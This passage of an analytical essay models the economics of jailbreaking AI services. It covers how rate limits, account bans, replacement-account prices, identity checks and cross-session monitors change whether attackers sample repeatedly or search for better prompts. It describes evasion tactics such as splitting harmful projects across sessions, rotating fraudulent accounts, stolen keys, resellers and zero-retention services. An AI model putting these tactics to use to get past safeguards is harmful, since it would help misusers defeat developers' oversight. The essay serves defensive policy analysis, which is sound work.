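| Hobbyist, 200 samples | No search, 0.2% chance | No search, 0.002% chance |
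| API abuser, 10,000 samples | 80 steps, 34% chance | 80 steps, 0.4% chance |
| Well-resourced group, continuing until it succeeds | 105 steps, effort of about 12,300 samples | 153 steps, effort of about 64,000 samples |

The hobbyist and the API abuser keep the same split and mostly fail. The group moves towards search, because each extra search step now saves many more samples. Its total effort rises about fivefold, which is well within its budget of a million samples. Refusal training that lowered p a hundredfold on every request would have the same effect.

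Uneven refusal training affects each attacker differently. A hobbyist with one easy request may hardly notice it, and does best to sample a few times before trying anything else. An API abuser serving many customers can answer the easy requests by sampling and abandon the rest. A group that needs every answer for a project has to search on the hardest requests, each of which could take thousands of attempts by sampling alone.

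Clustered misses give all three attackers less reason to repeat the same request. The hobbyist, who can't afford an automatic search, has to reword the request by hand or find a published jailbreak, and each patch makes published jailbreaks less likely to work. The API abuser can search once and resell the result until the developer patches it, but a monitor's alarms give the developer grounds to ban the abuser's accounts. The abuser may find it more attractive to switch to another company's model when that model costs under $300 to jailbreak. The well-resourced group shifts furthest towards search, because it can pay experts to look for a blind spot and then check whether the answers they get through it are any good.

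## How rate limits and account bans change the split

When a monitor blocks a harmful answer, the developer can then ban the account that asked for it. Developers also set rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can send in a given time. Both defences change how many attempts an attacker can make and how much time or money each one takes, but they don't change p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

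### When a daily limit binds

If each account can make L attempts a day, an attacker with A accounts and D days can make at most

N = L × A × D

attempts. The limit binds if this is fewer than the attacker wants. The table below takes its numbers of attempts from the invented example and assumes accounts and days that are plausible for each attacker:

| | Attempts wanted | Accounts | Days | Possible at 100 per account per day | Limit that would bind |
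|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 200 | 1 | 14 | 1,400 | Below about 14 a day |
| API abuser | 10,000 | 50 | 21 | 105,000 | Below about 10 a day |
| Well-resourced group | 1,000,000 | 3,500 | 90 | 31.5 million | Below about 3 a day |

A limit of 100 requests a day would stop none of these attackers. A tighter limit would stop the hobbyist first and the group last. But the service would become useless to ordinary customers long before the limit reached three requests a day, because a programmer with a coding agent can send hundreds in an afternoon.

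Companies set ordinary rate limits to ration computing capacity and sell larger plans, so those limits may be far from the number of attempts an attacker needs. When Claude Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic let subscribers spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week, after which they had to buy usage credits. An attacker with money or a stolen key can pay to get past such a limit.

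Misuse cases show how much traffic an account can send. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Zhipu ran 770,609 exchanges over ten days in June 2026 while rotating through 273 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 280 per account per day. At that rate, 50 accounts could make the API abuser's 10,000 attempts in less than a day.

A limit that binds pushes the attacker towards search. Suppose the API abuser has $100, enough for 10,000 attempts at one cent each, but the limit allows only 1,000. Those attempts use $10, and the other $90 pays for 97 search steps, which raise p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 0.001% to about 0.029%. For an abuser who both searches and samples, the limit lowers the overall chance of success from 34% to 25%. For one who only samples, it lowers that chance from 9.5% to 1%. The example assumes that the search runs on the attacker's own computer,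 against an open model, and that the resulting prompt also works on the guarded model.

Developers could instead limit refused or blocked requests. Someone sampling at p = 0.1% fails 999 times in 1,000, while most customers are rarely refused. If each account were allowed ten failures a day, the hobbyist could make only about 140 attempts in two weeks, and the programmer would probably never notice the limit.

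### How long an account lasts

Let d be the detection rate, the probability that a failed attempt gets the account banned. Each attempt can end in three ways. It succeeds with probability p, it fails and brings a ban with probability (1 − p) × d, or it fails unnoticed and leaves the attacker where they started. If S is the chance of succeeding before a ban, then

S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d) × S,

and solving for S gives

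S = p / (p + d(1 − p)).

| Per-attempt success rate (p) | d = 0.1% | d = 1% | d = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 91% | 50% | 9.2% |
| 10% | 99% | 92% | 53% |

When the chance that an attempt succeeds (p) and the chance that it gets the account banned (d) are both small, the attacker's chance of success with one account depends only on the ratio of p to d. The attacker can't make up for a low p by making more attempts from that account, because each attempt also risks a ban. At p = 0.1% and d = 1%, the attacker uses an average of about 11 accounts per success. If search raises p to 1%, the average falls to about two.

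Bans for failed attempts can be a serious obstacle for a hobbyist with a single account. The published jailbreak in the earlier example gave the hobbyist an 18% chance of success within 200 attempts, and a 1% chance of detection per failed attempt reduces that to 8%. But these bans do almost nothing against a finished universal jailbreak. If the jailbreak works half the time, the chance of success before a ban (S) is 99%. The developer has to detect successful attempts to stop its use.

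A constant d is a simplification. Anthropic lists "repeated violations" of its usage policy as a reason for a ban, which suggests that the risk starts low and rises. Suppose the developer notices one failure in ten and bans an account after noticing ten. The account still lasts about 100 failures on average, and at p = 0.1% the chance of success is 9.5%, close to the 9.1% from the simple formula. On some services, a single flagged request probably carries little risk. OpenAI, for example, invited users whose chats it had flagged for cybersecurity risk to "try rephrasing" if the flag seemed wrong.

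Bans also take time, and Anthropic says that some of Fable 5's defences look for patterns of misuse after it has happened. Suppose a ban takes effect a day after the failure that triggered it, with p = 0.1% and d = 1%. An attacker who can make 850 more attempts in that day, the rate per account in Alibaba's campaign, has a 61% chance of success with each account. If a rate limit allows only 20 more, the chance is 11%. A rate limit may therefore help more by reducing the attempts an attacker can make before a ban takes effect than by capping the total.

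### The price of a replacement account

An attacker with money can replace a banned account. If a replacement costs $20 and d is 1%, an attempt that used to cost one cent costs

$0.01 + 1% × $20 = $0.21.

In the invented example, a search step costs $0.92, which pays for 92 attempts without bans but only 4.4 with them. Under the stopping rule, search is worthwhile while the attacker can afford more than a certain number of further samples. Bans lower that number from about 2,650 to about 126.

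Only some attackers will move money into search as a result. Both thresholds come to about $26.50, so an API abuser with a fixed $100 still takes 80 search steps and then gets far fewer samples. A group that keeps going until it succeeds searches for longer, because an extra search step still costs $0.92 but now saves more than that in lost accounts.

All this holds only if the search happens outside the monitored service. If each step instead sends 92 requests to the service, and those requests are as likely to bring a ban as any others, the price of search rises 21-fold too:

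| | No bans | Bans, search outside the service | Bans, search on the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| API abuser with $100, chance of success | 34% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Well-resourced group, average cost of one success | $123 | $246 | About $2,600 |

If the group hides its search, its cost only doubles, because it searches until p reaches its limit of 0.2% and then loses about five accounts. The average cost for a group that only sampled would rise from $1,000 to $21,000. The ban is therefore a strong defence against sampling, but it is a strong defence against search only when a good prompt is hard to find elsewhere.

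How well prompts transfer between models therefore matters a great deal, but there is little evidence on it. The 15% success rate that Ehghaghi and colleagues measured was for transfer between two small open models. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says that transfer has weakened as companies' private training methods diverge, and that newer attacks search by querying the target directly. If he is right, attackers on the strongest services increasingly belong in the last column of the table.

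Searching by rewriting a prompt is also in that column because the attacker tests each new version on the real target. A rewrite and its test cost about 1.05 cents before bans and 21.05 cents after, but their cost relative to a sample hardly changes.

A large organisation could afford even the costs in the last column. At d = 1% and $20 an account, the AI laboratory's test of more than 12,000 ways to extract Claude's reasoning would have used up about 120 accounts, costing about $2,400.

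The jailbreak prices from Timm and colleagues don't include the cost of lost accounts. In the first round alone, they sent each model 40,000 attempts for the random combinations. If 1% of those attempts had each led to the loss of a $20 account, the lost accounts would have cost about $8,000 per model. The average price of a universal jailbreak would then have risen from $58 to about $185 on Grok 4.5 and from $278 to about $720 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

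The assumed $20 is probably too high for many attackers. Gleave considers account bans weak for now because resale markets make them cheap to get around. Anthropic doesn't allow accounts in China, but he says "everyone I know in China has a Claude account".

His remedy is a minimum deposit, which makes new accounts more expensive without requiring the provider to identify customers. It works only if the ban comes while much of the deposit is unspent. At one cent an attempt, a $20 deposit buys 2,000 attempts. With d = 1%, an account lasts about 100 attempts, so the attacker forfeits most of the money and each attempt costs about 20 cents. With d = 0.01%, the attacker usually spends the whole deposit before any ban, and each attempt costs about 1.1 cents.

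### What developers disclose about bans

Anthropic publishes its totals every six months on Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026). With the editions of February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026, they cover two years:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
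| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. The totals don't separate bans for weapons requests from bans for spam, stolen cards or use from unsupported countries, so they can't show how likely a jailbreaker is to lose an account. They also don't show how many blocked requests an account sends before a ban, which is needed to estimate d.

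The distillation cases give a rough ceiling on d, the ban rate per request, for one kind of misuse. A developer can ban each account only once, so Zhipu's 273 accounts received at most one ban per 2,800 exchanges, or 0.035%. Xiaomi sent more than 400,000 requests through more than 1,500 accounts, so its ban rate was at most about 0.4%. These requests mostly looked like ordinary work, so d could be much higher for someone who keeps asking about nerve agents.

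Bans cost the attacker more when one discovery exposes many accounts. Anthropic says it tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one at a time. In one case it linked a reseller of Claude access to an account farm it had already banned. If each discovery led to bans on ten linked accounts, the attempt that cost $0.21 would cost $2.01.

In a large campaign, replacing banned accounts can add little to the cost of each exchange. Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts together. Replacing them at $20 each would have cost about $100,000, or less than a tenth of a cent for each of the campaign's 151 million exchanges.

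Anthropic can also demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. It doesn't report how many accounts it has checked or how many passed.

Enforcement also costs developers sales. *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites Anthropic's share-sale filing, which estimated that customers who broke the company's rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The company warned investors that tighter restrictions could slow its growth.

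### Finding related requests across conversations

A monitor that checks one conversation at a time has trouble detecting either kind of effort. An attacker who sends the same request in 500 new chats looks like 500 people who each asked once. If the attacker instead splits a project into harmless parts, they may never send a request that the monitor would flag, so d stays near zero however many parts there are.

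*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a defender that could track a user's requests across separate conversations against an attacker that could use a weaker, unguarded model alongside the guarded one. Splitting the work beat the best single-message and multi-turn jailbreaks, at least on the biology and cybersecurity questions in the test. A monitor that looked for clusters of harmful requests reduced the misuse, but splitting could still often evade it.

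*Magnet* (2026) also found that splitting a task slowly across sessions worked in several domains and on several model families. It attributes this more to the lack of memory between sessions than to long conversations. Summarising a user's history doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because irrelevant material can hide the relevant signal when a monitor reduces the history to a single measure. The paper recommends that defenders track what the system has helped the user produce so far instead of trying to guess intent.

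That advice fits the ban model well. Suppose a project has five parts, and each has a 1% chance of bringing a ban on its own. An attacker with one account finishes all five 95% of the time. If the developer instead has a 50% chance of recognising the project and banning the account at each part from the third onwards, the attacker finishes only 12.5% of the time. Unless the developer can link accounts, the attacker could avoid this by using a separate account for each part, for an extra $80 at $20 an account.

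*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives researchers a larger common test for such monitors. It includes 1,165 records of split-up tasks and compares monitors built on open and commercial models. Gemma 4, the model behind its main monitor, also wrote some of the records, so that monitor may judge them more or less accurately than real traffic. The paper includes other monitors to check for this, but tests them on the same records.

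For repeated sampling, it would be useful to know how d rises with the number of similar requests. A developer could measure this by sending one blocked request repeatedly from test accounts and recording when each account is banned. If repetition raised d from 1% to 10%, an attempt in the example would cost $2.01, and the search threshold would fall to about 13 samples.

### Trusted access

A developer that knows who its customers are can vary its safeguards between them. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* treats access control and monitoring as the two main safeguards for a model in use.

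Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted version of Fable 5, only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing for defensive security work. An outsider can't buy an account, so they would have to compromise a partner or recruit someone inside one before more attempts or a better prompt could help.

OpenAI's scheme is much broader. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme started in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people who prove more about their work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Digital Today reported that by May the programme had thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. In OpenAI's example of a request to demonstrate a publicly known software flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 service flagged the chat or offered a harmless alternative, while a verified user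 got a working demonstration.

The programme is now part of a wider one called Daybreak. OpenAI weighs an applicant's identity, intended use and risk before it grants access. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, individuals also need hardware security keys, small devices that confirm a login. The keys matter because a stolen verified account would be far more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one. The attacker would need no jailbreak for anything the account can already do.

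Verification works in the model mainly by raising the price of a replacement identity. If a new verified identity cost $2,000 instead of $20, the group that searches outside the service would pay about $10,100 per success on average at d = 1%, up from $246. Nearly all of that would go to replacing about five lost identities. This would deter most API abusers but not a state service.

Trusted access also means that strict limits on everyone else do less harm, because professionals have another way to get their work done. Anthropic concludes from its biology cases that programmes of this kind are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities. It argues that a classifier can't reliably tell what a user intends when the same experiment could lead to a drug or a toxin.

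### Attackers whom bans do not reach

Every formula here assumes that the attacker bears the loss of a banned account. If the attacker uses a stolen key, its owner pays for the attempts and suffers the ban. The attacker only needs another stolen key, which may take almost no effort to get if they already have a supply.

Anthropic found one reseller account serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. A monitor that totals requests by account would combine their projects, and banning the account for one customer's misuse would cut off all of them. That customer could presumably move to another reseller.

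Some legitimate contracts also limit what a developer can see. Under zero data retention, the developer agrees not to keep a customer's prompts and answers, usually to protect confidential work. The platform that gave virologists covert access to American models used a zero-retention service to hide their requests, and the virologists still reached Claude through zero-retention partners after Anthropic banned the platform's accounts. Anthropic now regards some data retention as necessary for offering advanced biology safely. But keeping and linking every customer's history would expose far more private material if someone stole it or a court demanded it.

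A ban applies only at the company that issues it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes trying several models as a race between finding a weak one and attracting enough attention to be noticed. Suppose an attacker has one account at each of four services, all with p = 0.1% and d = 1%. The chance of at least one success is 32%. If p is 1% at one of the four, the chance is 63%, mostly because of that service. Companies that share information about banned users can reduce the number of services an attacker gets to try.

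An open model has no account to ban, so in the formulas d is zero and only the attacker's computing power limits N. Gleave says FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open model, while the strongest commercial services can take a determined expert weeks. Bans that make attempts on a guarded service harder therefore give attackers more reason to switch to an open model.

### Bans on honest customers

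Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026. At least that many bans were mistakes, since many people never appeal. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistakes. That estimate is probably too high, because people who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal.

Filters block biologists and chemists more often than other users, so a 1% chance of a ban after every blocked request would be far too harsh for them. A biologist with ten mistaken blocks a month would have a 10% chance of losing the account in the first month and a 70% chance within a year.

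A developer can avoid this by banning only after clearly dangerous requests, but d then falls for any attacker whose failed attempts look like a biologist's requests. Identity checks help professionals who can prove where they work, but they do less for students, amateurs and people without suitable documents. A deposit large enough to deter an API abuser would also keep out some customers who can't afford it.
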